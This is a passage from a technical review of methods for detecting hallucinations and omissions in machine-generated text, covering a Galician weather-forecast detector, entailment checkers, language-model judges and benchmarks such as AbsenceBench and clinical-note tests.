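González-Corbelle and colleagues did not use a combined score. They wrote a program that lists individual hallucinations and omissions, and tested it on their own data. The collection of 3,033 tables and Spanish descriptions, which they named MeteoGalicia-ES, runs from 2010 to 2020. They sorted the 20 permitted values into six categories:

| Category | Values | Share of cells (%) | Tables with at least one (%) |
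|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | sunny intervals, clouds, high clouds, cloudy with sunny spells, covered | 47.3 | 93.7 |
| Rain | weak rains, showers, rain, weak showers, drizzle, cloudy with showers | 27.6 | 68.8 |
| Clear | clear | 21.5 | 47.3 |
| Snow | snow showers, snow, hail, sleet | 1.7 | 14.4 |
| Fog | fog, fog banks, mist | 1.6 | 40.5 |
| Storm | storm | 0.3 | 8.4 |

Fog fills fewer than 2% of cells but appears in two out of five tables, so forecasters often have to decide whether a small patch is worth mentioning. On average, their descriptions contain 2.53 references to weather values, 1.66 to places and about 1.07 to times of day. The last figure is probably too low because the search for time expressions was simple.

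To produce texts for the detector, González-Corbelle and colleagues adapted a system for describing charts. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, wrote sentences with gaps, and BETO, a language model for Spanish, filled them. For each gap that stood for a table value, BETO chose the candidate that best fitted the sentence, and the candidates included other values from the same weather category. This made the sentences natural, but it may also have introduced values that were not in the table.

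Training took about half an hour on one graphics card. González-Corbelle and colleagues did not aim for a very good system, because one that made no errors would have left nothing to detect. The error counts are therefore a poor measure of how well neural systems can describe the weather.

### Checking in both directions

The detector compares two sets, the different weather values in the table and the weather values named in the text:

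- A value that is in the table but not in the text is an omission.
- A value that is in the text but not in the table is a "basic" hallucination.

The detector also checks places. The agency's style guide specifies how forecasters should refer to parts of the region, and González-Corbelle and colleagues took from it 48 expressions and the zones each one covers. If a text forecasts clouds on the Atlantic coast and the table has none there, the detector reports a "spatial" hallucination. The researchers regard basic hallucinations as extrinsic and spatial ones as intrinsic.

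The following table is invented, with four zones in place of 32:

| Zone | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| North coast | fog banks | clouds | rain |
| West coast | clouds | rain | rain |
| Inland north | clear | clear | clouds |
| Inland south | clear | high clouds | clear |

Suppose a system writes: "Rain and hail on the coast in the morning. Sunny inland, with fog banks in the south."

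The table contains five different values: fog banks, clouds, rain, clear and high clouds. The text names three permitted values: rain, hail and fog banks. The detector ignores "sunny" because it is not one of the 20 permitted values. Comparing the two sets gives three omissions (clouds, clear and high clouds) and one basic hallucination (hail). The place check then shows that rain occurs on the coast, but that the only southern zone has no fog banks, so the mention of fog banks is a spatial hallucination.

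Both hallucinations the detector flags are real errors. Among the omissions, clouds are missing from the text, but a reader might not mind, since high clouds fill only one cell of twelve and a forecaster would probably leave them out too. "Clear" is a false alarm, because "sunny" expresses it. The detector also fails to catch that the text forecasts rain on the coast in the morning, when the table has none there until the afternoon.

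### What the detector found

González-Corbelle and colleagues ran the detector on 272 generated texts. They describe the test set as 15 per cent of the collection, but 15 per cent would be about 455 texts, and they do not explain the difference.

| Type of error | Detected | Judged admissible by a meteorologist |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | in 160 texts (59%) | many of a random sample, number not given |
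| Basic hallucination | 35 | 10 |
| Spatial hallucination | 11 | 2 |

The two kinds of hallucination add up to 46, so at most 17 per cent of the texts contained one that the detector could find. A meteorologist rated 12 of the 46 as admissible and the other 34 as partially admissible or inadmissible.

The 12 flags were correct, because in each case the text named a value that the table did not support. The ratings measure how serious a hallucination is, so a developer who wanted warnings only about serious ones would find 34 of the 46 flags (74 per cent) useful.

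### What the meteorologist accepted

The best-documented admissible hallucination is the forecast of showers "accompanied by hail". The meteorologist accepted it based on his knowledge of when hail is possible, which is not in the table. The network's only source of that knowledge was the habits of the forecasters who wrote its training texts.

Those habits appear in the references. In four of the 12 admissible cases, the meteorologist's own description also mentioned values that were not in the table. In one of them, both the generated text and the reference predicted a storm with hail, while the table contained only "storm". The forecasters may have had good reason to expect hail in such conditions. The rater may also have accepted these phrases because they are common in the agency's forecasts. The ratings don't show which explanation is correct.

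González-Corbelle and colleagues suggest running the detector on the training pairs to find and correct references like these before training. This would remove one source of unsupported mentions of hail. It would also remove some statements that the agency's forecasters consider reasonable, unless somebody added the hail to the table instead of deleting it from the text.

Their example for omissions pairs the table value "high clouds" with the text "open skies will prevail". The detector reports an omission because "high clouds" does not appear in the text. The meteorologist considered the text valid and thought it conveyed the right information.

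He also accepted omissions where the information really was missing. He said leaving something out is less serious in weather reports than in some other fields, and he sometimes preferred the shorter text to one that listed every value. A list of synonyms could fix the "high clouds" case by stopping the detector from flagging "open skies", but it would not show which values a forecaster can safely leave out.

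### Weaknesses of the design

Because it matches values exactly, the detector reports a false omission when a text uses a synonym for a value in the table, such as "open skies". It also misses hallucinations that are worded as synonyms for values not in the table. If a text forecast lightning on a day without storms, the detector would find no hallucination, because "lightning" is not one of the 20 values. González-Corbelle and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They could have reduced it by using the accepted synonyms listed in the style guide, from which they had already built a dictionary to count weather terms in the human texts.

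The detector does not check times of day, even though the average description mentions at least one. It therefore does not check the doubtful claim in the hail forecast that showers would be "more frequent in the morning". Times are harder to add than synonyms, because the style guide gives no vocabulary for them and forecasters disagree about phrases such as "by evening".

The omission check ignores places as well. If a table has storms in both the north and the south, the check passes a text that mentions only the northern storm, because the word "storm" appears. The program also treats all values alike, so a missing storm counts the same as a missing patch of high cloud.

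Only one meteorologist rated the hallucinations, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. Another meteorologist might have rejected the mention of hail. With 12 admissible cases in total, a few changed ratings would alter the result considerably.

At least 226 of the 272 texts had no hallucination flag, and nobody searched them for hallucinations the detector had missed. The detector's recall is therefore unknown, and the 46 hallucinations it flagged may not include every one the system produced. To estimate recall, someone would have to check a sample of the unflagged texts against their tables.

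The omission figure can't be compared with human writing because González-Corbelle and colleagues did not run the detector on the meteorologists' descriptions, although they had one for every table. Their statistics suggest that the detector would find omissions in many of them. The last column of the category table adds up to 2.73, so the average table contains values from 2.73 categories and at least that many different values. The average human description refers to only 2.53 values, even counting synonyms.

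Under exact matching of its English translation, for example, the reference for the hail day mentions showers but omits weak showers and sunny intervals, the other two values in the three zones shown earlier. If about 59 per cent of the human texts had omissions, the system would be leaving out no more than the people it learned from, but if only 30 per cent did, it would have a problem. Readers cannot tell from the published results which figure is closer to the truth.

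Most of these faults come from this program, not from the idea of matching values. The restaurant tools show that matching can be accurate when the subject is narrow and someone spends enough time on the wording. Weather descriptions are well suited to matching because they have only 20 values and an official style guide. But better patterns would still not determine which omissions matter.

### Later work

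The same group has improved the data more than the detector. *Nos_MeteoGalicia-GL Data-to-Text* (Corbelle, Diz and colleagues, 2023) provides 3,302 tables with descriptions in Galician. Staff at the group's research centre checked that the descriptions were consistent with the tables, which addresses the problem of reference descriptions that mention weather not supported by the tables.

González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) also studied how many texts a human evaluation needs, in *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*. Three people rated 246 generated texts for fluency, naturalness and content on a five-point scale. When the researchers repeatedly sampled from these ratings, 24 texts were enough to reproduce the overall distribution of scores in at least 90 per cent of cases.

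The finding that three raters are better than one applies to general ratings, not to rare errors. At the rate found in 2022, a sample of 24 texts would contain about four detected hallucinations, too few to estimate what share of them an expert would accept. More ratings from one person also cannot show whether a second person would agree.

In September 2024, González Corbelle's *Improving Robustness and Reproducibility in Validation of Natural Language Generation Systems* described the detector and its results as they stood in 2022. Adding knowledge about places and times was still future work, and whether a similar detector could work outside weather forecasting remained an open question.

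*MeteoGalEus* (Vivel-Couso, Pramata and colleagues, 2026) introduced the group's newer collection, which adds temperature and wind to the state of the sky. Numbers would need a different kind of matching, since "around 20 degrees" can fairly describe 19 or 21. Vivel-Couso and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised their best model's BLEU score from 0.02 to 0.17 and its ROUGE score from 0.20 to 0.35. The texts became more like the forecasters' own, but these scores don't measure whether they contained fewer hallucinations or omissions.

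## Entailment models and language models as judges of accuracy

The Galician detector reported an omission when a forecast described the table value "high clouds" as "open skies", because it compared words rather than meanings. A developer can add synonyms by hand, but must rewrite the list for every new subject. Dušek and Kasner instead used a model already trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Such an entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

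Dušek and Kasner used a version of RoBERTa, a neural network from 2019, that other researchers had trained on a general collection of premises and hypotheses. They did not train it further.

### Checking entailment in both directions

The entailment model works on prose, so the detector first uses a template to turn each input fact into a sentence. For restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates, one for each attribute. If an attribute has no template, the detector can use the universal template "The [attribute] of [subject] is [value]."

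The detector finds omissions by taking the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. It marks a fact as missing if entailment is not the most probable of the three outcomes. It finds hallucinations by joining all the facts into one premise and taking the whole text as the hypothesis.

In the Blue Spice example, the two facts describe a riverside pub, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The detector makes three checks:

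| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | passed |
| Both facts | The text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | hallucination |

The detector's confidence that the text is correct is the lowest of the entailment probabilities, in this case 0.04.

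Both flags are right, but the probabilities behind them are odd. The model treats "Blue Spice is a pub" as a contradiction of the text, but the correct label is "neutral" because a pub can admit children. The error doesn't affect the flags because the detector treats contradiction and neutral alike. But a developer who used the same probabilities to separate intrinsic hallucinations from extrinsic ones would misclassify the claim about children.

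### How often the detector was right

Dušek and Kasner tested the detector on the restaurant descriptions and on WebNLG, which pairs short texts with facts from a database built from Wikipedia. For the restaurant descriptions, they compared its results with those of a handwritten pattern-matching script. In 93.3 per cent of cases the two agreed on whether a text was correct, and in 91.1 per cent they also agreed on the type of error. For WebNLG, they compared the detector's results with crowd workers' ratings on a three-point scale, counting a text as correct if its average rating was 2.5 or more. The detector's accuracy was just above 75 per cent.

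Dušek and Kasner then looked at 100 disagreements from each collection and judged the detector right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. The script had ignored invented details such as "with full service", and the crowd workers had given low ratings to clumsy sentences that were accurate. The detector's real accuracy was therefore probably higher than reported.

It also wrongly rejected "cheap" as a description of prices under £20, and "adult-only" for a place listed as not family-friendly. Bad templates caused other errors. One template for nationality, "[subject] was [value]", produces a good sentence with "French" but not with "United States".

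A smaller test used 400 texts by the restaurant system TGen that experts had labelled. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Checker | Faulty texts found (of 38) | Correct texts flagged (of 362) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten script | 38 | 2 |
| Entailment detector, handwritten templates | 36 | 7 |
| Entailment detector, universal template | 37 | 66 |
| TGen's own trained checker | 38 | 289 |

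The universal template produced over nine times as many false alarms as the eight handwritten ones. A weather agency would need to take similar care when turning its cells into sentences.

However, the test shows very little about hallucination. A keyword tool that checks only whether the input facts are present also separated the faulty texts from the correct ones perfectly. Every faulty text must therefore have had a missing or wrong fact, so a checker could score well without recognising any additions.

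The detector's accuracy fell to 70 per cent on texts written by people, which vary more in wording. Many of the errors concerned whether a text had to call the place a restaurant. Without that attribute, accuracy was 76.5 per cent and recall 97.6 per cent.

### Breaking the text into smaller checks

The detector counts any fact missing from the text as an omission, so its omission check is of little use for a forecast that summarises 96 cells. The hallucination check doesn't require the text to mention every fact, but it gives one label to the whole text. A forecast with one invented word gets the same label as one with ten, and the label doesn't show where the problem is. Dušek and Kasner left long texts for later work.

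Several later methods split the text into single claims and check each one. The Galician forecast with the hail, for example, might become "There will be showers", "Some showers will be stormy", "Hail will accompany some showers" and "Showers will be more frequent in the morning". A checker can then reject the claim about hail and still accept that there will be showers. Checking claims individually also allows a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of supported claims that Thulke and colleagues reported for ClimateGPT.

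Splitting a text into separate claims can hide errors that depend on context. For example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" would pass if checked alone, because it misleads only when it follows a sentence about the other team.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes two related methods. The first extracts facts from the source and the generated text as triples of subject, relation and object, and computes precision and recall from their overlap. Extraction tends to lose complicated or implied information. The second method generates questions from both the source and the text, answers each question from both, and reports the share of answers that match. For the hail forecast, a question might be "What will accompany the showers?" The text gives "hail" and the table gives no answer, which points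 to a hallucination.

The question method needs one model to write the questions and another to answer them, and a mistake by either can make the result wrong. It also works best when the answer appears in the source word for word. To answer a question about a forecast such as "Where will the showers be heaviest?", the model has to compare many cells in the weather table.

Another option is to train a small model as a checker for one task. TGen's checker, in the last row of the table above, is an early example. It flagged 327 of the 400 texts, which makes it useless for deciding which reports to publish. Yet a checker of this kind greatly reduced TGen's errors when the system used it to choose among candidate texts. Choosing among candidates only requires the checker to score better texts higher, so it can work even if it scores every text too low.

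Newer trained checkers are much better. Xu and colleagues' 2025 checker separated faulty from correct texts 89 per cent of the time, though the errors were planted. Malin and colleagues reviewed ways of evaluating summaries, answers to questions and translations, and found that large language models were most often the evaluators that agreed best with human judgement.

### Language models that mark errors

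A large language model can read the data and the text together and list the errors with their positions. Kasner and Dusek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, used GPT-4 in this way to test open models on QUINTD, a benchmark they built from public data services. QUINTD covers weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey matches, health and population statistics, and facts about people and places. It has no reference texts, so a checker has to compare each output with the data.

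Kasner and Dusek tested Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, three open models with about seven billion parameters each. The models wrote fluently, but 76 to 86 per cent of their texts contained at least one error, depending on the model and the annotator.

Those models are now several generations old. When GPT-5.1 judged texts by newer models on the same benchmark in 2026, it marked errors in an average of 60 per cent of the texts by Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to the older models, and 36 per cent of those by GPT-4.1. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the judge changed. Weather forecasts improved least, with errors marked in 98 per cent of Qwen3-8B's.

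The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge's accuracy. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with human annotators at marking errors in generated text. Four models wrote about 1,300 short texts from newly collected data on weather, phones and football. Two of these four, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, were also among the six that marked errors. Annotators marked each error and assigned it one of six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive or other. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. For each error, a model had to give a reason, copy the faulty words and choose a category. A program then located those words in the text.

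The human annotators were crowd workers selected with a test, much as Thomson and Reiter's annotators had been for basketball reports. Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 passed.

Kasner and colleagues measured agreement by counting the characters that both annotators marked. Suppose a person marks "hail" and a model marks "accompanied by hail". Both have marked the same error, but only four of the model's 19 characters overlap with the person's, so precision is 0.21, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.35. Low scores are therefore normal in this kind of work. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 with each other was only 0.44.

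These are the results for 1,200 texts, with the crowd workers' marks as the standard:

| Annotator | F1, same category required | F1, any category | Texts with at least one mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | – | – | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 78 |
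| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 64 |

The last column shows how much the error rate depends on the annotator. GPT-4o marked errors in 95 per cent of the 1,200 texts, and DeepSeek-R1 in 56 per cent. A model can also match the human error rate without marking the same errors. Gemini and the crowd workers both marked errors in 71 per cent of the texts, but Gemini's F1 of 0.28 shows that many of its marks were in different places or categories from theirs.

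The three best models agreed with people about as well as crowd workers who annotated the same texts agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that the models were accurate, because the crowd workers often made mistakes themselves. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of the models' marks on these texts and 108 of the crowd workers'. They judged 52 of the models' marks correct and 26 plainly wrong, compared with 49 and 31 for the crowd workers. The rest were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide.

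The sample of model marks contained equal numbers from each category, which gives rare and difficult categories more weight than they have in practice. But the review still shows that the human marks were a weak standard. When a model and a crowd worker disagreed, the model was often right. Across the whole review, which also covered propaganda in news articles, people had marked only about half of the text that the models marked correctly.

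The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, or marked a rounded number as an error. They sometimes misread the data, for example by stating that wind speeds were missing when the table contained them. GPT-4o occasionally marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage agreed with the data.

Detailed guidelines helped the models. When Kasner and colleagues removed them in a separate trial, F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

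Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. The judges in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models have been released since, so the judges' error rates are out of date, though the crowd workers' error rate probably still holds.

### Two judges on the same forecasts

Song and colleagues repeated the QUINTD tests in 2026 with newer models and used two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both judges received the data, the text and the same instructions, which were to list every incorrect, uncheckable or misleading statement and any other fault, to accept reasonable rounding and to ignore omissions.

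The weather task asks for a five-day forecast from a long list of timed readings, about 3,300 tokens on average. In a forecast for Goulding in the United States, the best small model gives 7.77°C and moderate rain for 3 January, which is correct for noon. It then gives 7.46°C and overcast skies for "the following day", but in the data that reading is for 6 p.m. on 3 January. For 7 January it predicts heavy rain and 17.19°C, but all four readings for that day show overcast skies and no rain, and the highest temperature is 16.6°C. A program that only checked whether values occur in the data would accept 7.46, so a judge has to connect the value with its date to find the error.

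The small model had learned from a larger one, a method called distillation. Song and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the WebNLG facts, write texts for 100 sets of weather data, and trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on the results. After this training alone, the small model made 6.78 errors per forecast, compared with 6.10 when they only prompted it. They then gave the large model simplified copies of the data as well, with fewer fields and three readings a day. After training on about 1,100 such examples, the small model made 2.01 errors per forecast.

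| System | Errors per forecast, GPT-5.1 | Errors per forecast, Gemini | Faulty forecasts, GPT-5.1 (%) | Faulty forecasts, Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.76 | not tested | 49 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 2.53 | 3.69 | 92 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.86 | 2.40 | 69 | 81 |
| Gemma3-27B, prompted | 4.98 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma3-27B, fine-tuned | 2.48 | 4.85 | 43 | 89 |
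| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 6.10 | 7.19 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 2.01 | 4.33 | 70 | 96 |

Even the best system in the table made an error in about half of its weather forecasts. A distilled model with 1.7 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4.1 on weather, but fewer on the other four subjects.

The two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, mostly agree about which systems make more errors. Their average error counts for weather had a correlation of 0.91 across 14 systems, but the correlation for individual forecasts was only 0.55. Some close comparisons between systems also depend on the judge. GPT-5.1 rated the distilled model as more accurate than the prompted Qwen3-32B, which is almost 19 times larger, while Gemini rated the distilled model as less accurate.

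The gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini is largest for the fine-tuned Gemma3-27B. GPT-5.1 found faults in 43 per cent of its forecasts and Gemini in 89 per cent. Most of the difference comes from statements judged misleading but not strictly false, which Gemini marked in 45 per cent of these forecasts and GPT-5.1 in 4 per cent.

The judges also disagree about uncheckable statements, which the data neither support nor contradict, such as the mention of hail in the Galician forecast. By GPT-5.1's count, incorrect statements fell from 5.06 per forecast for the smallest prompted Qwen model to 1.70 for the largest and 0.34 for GPT-4.1. Uncheckable statements fell much less, from 0.50 to 0.35 for the largest Qwen model and 0.32 for GPT-4.1. These counts suggest that stronger models have largely stopped contradicting weather data but still add claims that can't be checked against them. Gemini's counts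 don't support the second part of that conclusion, because Gemini rarely labelled statements uncheckable, finding 0.10 per forecast for the smallest Qwen model and 0.07 for the largest.

### Checking the judges against people

To see which counts to trust, Song and colleagues had 240 texts annotated by three researchers who worked on the project and knew the field well. Four systems had generated the texts from 60 sets of data, 12 for each subject.

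For weather, they found an average of 0.78 errors per forecast for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, 1.67 for the distilled model, 3.42 for a small model fine-tuned on WebNLG and 3.89 for the small model with prompting alone. These averages had a correlation of 0.94 with GPT-5.1's, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-5.1 ranks systems reliably. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only four systems, and with so few, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. In the other subjects, the correlation ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones.

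The human figures also show the distilled model making about twice as many errors as its teacher. GPT-5.1's figures for the two models are almost equal on the full test set, at 2.01 and 1.86. Gemini's figures, 4.33 and 2.40, are closer to the human ratio.

A language model can agree with people on ranking and still mark many more errors. For the 48 weather forecasts in this test, the average annotator marked about 117 errors, GPT-5.1 marked 204 and Gemini marked 286. The annotators may have missed many errors, since checking a forecast against thousands of tokens of raw readings is tedious. The models may also have marked correct statements as errors. Nobody checked the disputed marks, so the true number of errors could be well below either model's count.

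The 48 forecasts are not a random sample either. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1's own marks to choose inputs so that each kind of error would appear. If GPT-5.1 tends to overlook some kind of error, this selection would make that tendency harder to notice.

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a competition for data-to-text systems in English and Spanish. Language models and people usually ranked the systems alike, but the models gave higher scores. By contrast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini marked more errors than people did in a different task. Models may simply be more lenient when asked for a score than when asked for a list of errors. In both cases, a developer can use a model to choose the better of two systems, but needs people to judge whether that system is good enough.

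### Fewer errors without saying less

Because the judges did not count omissions, a system could lower its error count by writing less. This happened in one of Song and colleagues' experiments, where they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG. When tested on ice hockey, this version made no errors, compared with 0.02 per text for the WebNLG version. But it scored 2.56 on a 1-to-5 scale for covering the important content, while the WebNLG version scored 3.99. It also made fewer errors and covered less when describing phones.

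Song and colleagues therefore had both judges score the coverage of four Qwen systems in each subject and estimate the share of important content that each text conveyed. Averaged over the five subjects, the distilled model covered more than the small model did with prompting alone, and nearly as much as its teacher. Song and colleagues conclude that distillation did not reduce errors by leaving content out.

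For weather, the distilled model conveyed slightly less of the important content than the prompted small model. GPT-5.1 estimated 40 per cent against 46 per cent, and Gemini 42 against 44. But by GPT-5.1's count, the distilled model made two thirds fewer errors, while its coverage was only about an eighth lower. Its forecasts were also longer on average, at 173 tokens compared with 126, so most of the improvement in accuracy must be real.

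These coverage scores are less reliable than the error counts. For individual weather forecasts, the two judges' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.37, probably because the judges had to decide which content was important. Song and colleagues did not include GPT-4.1 in the check, so its low error count on weather could partly come from forecasts that contain less information.

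## Why omissions are harder to detect than additions

An annotator can underline an invented word, such as "hail" in the Galician forecast, and compare it with the table. An omission leaves no word to underline, so the annotator has to go through the table, decide what the forecast should have mentioned, and look for each item in the text. Language models are much worse at finding omissions than additions, even in tests that don't require deciding what matters.

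### Finding a missing line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to code. The 4,302 tests average about 5,000 tokens each, counting both versions. A simple program that compares two files could solve them all.

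The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, had an average F1 of 0.71. GPT-4.1 reached 0.49 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.30. No model scored above 0.40 on the code changes.

To find out whether comparing two documents was the difficult part, Fu and colleagues reversed the task for three of the models. They inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems and code, as often as they had previously removed lines, and asked for the extra lines. In another experiment, they removed lines as before but put a mark, the words "missing line" in angle brackets, wherever one had been. These are the ranges of F1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick:

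| Task | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find inserted lines | about 0.99 | 0.86 or more |
| Find removed lines | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| Find removed lines, with every gap marked | 0.50 to 0.87 | 0.47 to 0.65 |

Over all three kinds of document, the marks raised the models' scores by an average of 42 per cent.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty between detecting omissions and additions to how attention works. At each step, the network compares the current position with a key, a list of numbers computed for each earlier token, and draws most information from the tokens whose keys match best. An inserted line has tokens with keys, but a removed line leaves none in the edited copy, so the network has nothing there to attend to. Marking the place where a line was removed gives the network some tokens to attend to at that point.

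The experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it. The marks also reveal the location and number of the gaps, which would help any reader, human or machine. Even with the marks, the models found fewer removed lines than they found inserted lines without marks, so the lack of a key can't fully explain the difficulty.

When Fu and colleagues removed between zero and half of a document's lines, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. A report that omits a single important fact may therefore be particularly hard to check. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of Gemini and Claude by only 7.9 per cent on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens per test, more than the two documents combined.

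Later models have solved part of AbsenceBench. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, had AI agents rebuild several benchmarks from written specifications. On the agents' versions of AbsenceBench, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.99 on poems and 1.00 on number sequences, but only 0.23 to 0.45 on code changes. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, ran similar tests on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. All three found almost every line inserted into code changes, but their scores for removed lines were far from perfect. These models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have followed, so the gap may now be smaller.

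### Reviewing a list

People who check a list face the same difficulty. They can question any item on it, but they can notice a missing item only if they think of it themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models that write answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to mark other systems' work.

In one test, researchers gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged whether each word fitted the rule, one at a time, or listed every word that did. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the largest model was still worse at listing than the smallest was at judging.

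The researchers then planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. Models with 7 to 14 billion weights caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones, though the difference was smaller for larger models. The models also objected to correct keys, so some of these catches were luck. With false alarms subtracted, they detected 30 per cent of the additions and 9 per cent of the omissions, and the figure for omissions was within the margin of error of zero. In 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, the model-written keys had about ten times as many omissions as additions, although that count depends on another language model's judgement.

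When a short rule defined the correct answers, reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. It did not help the same model write better tests for computer programs, where the requirements come as prose and examples. Choosing the facts for a weather report is closer to writing those tests, since no short rule defines which of 96 cells a reader needs.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

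The missing lines in AbsenceBench are easy to define because the rest of the copy is identical to the original. Omissions are harder to define in a summary, which rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language-model judges in this setting. The judges compared transcripts of medical consultations with notes like those from "AI scribes", programs that now listen to consultations and draft the record for doctors. In three published audits of such programs, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors.

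Fox works at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method the team designed. The team has released its test pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results.

The researchers needed notes in which a known fact was certainly missing. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the standard because all 98 that the team compared with their transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The team therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and then planted one error in a copy. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with something added or altered.

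Removing a fact from the clinical notes was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models.

The team built eight judges around the same GPT model by combining three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
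- whether to ask once, or ask eight times and combine the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below the clean one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. One judge, for example, ordered 27 per cent of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 63 per cent, so it scored 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

The results below cover 495 of the pairs. The last two columns give the share of notes that each judge flagged when it saw one note at a time.

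| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omitted | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Also completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
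| Also completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Also completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Also completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The judges told to check only for support missed omissions, as expected, but those told to look for missing content did little better. When they gave yes-or-no answers, they flagged about 40 per cent of the notes with an omission and about a third of the clean ones, so the instruction mostly made them more likely to flag any note.

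Paired tests also overstate how well the judges would detect omissions in practice, because a hospital never has a clean copy to compare with the note. When shown one note at a time, the judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges without changing the task. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13 to 26 per cent in a judge that Composo already used, while false alarms stayed at 12 per cent. Automatically rewriting the prompts produced no improvement that held up on consultations reserved for the final test. A Gemini model showed the same imbalance with two of the designs, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on additions and alterations but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. It was more useful on single notes, where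 one design caught about 20 per cent of those with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4 per cent.

Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues did not test any, but they cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. The texts and task differed from those given to the judges, so the comparison is rough.

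### Listing the facts and checking each one

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. Fox and colleagues therefore replaced the general question with many specific ones:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically relevant facts, about 39 on average.
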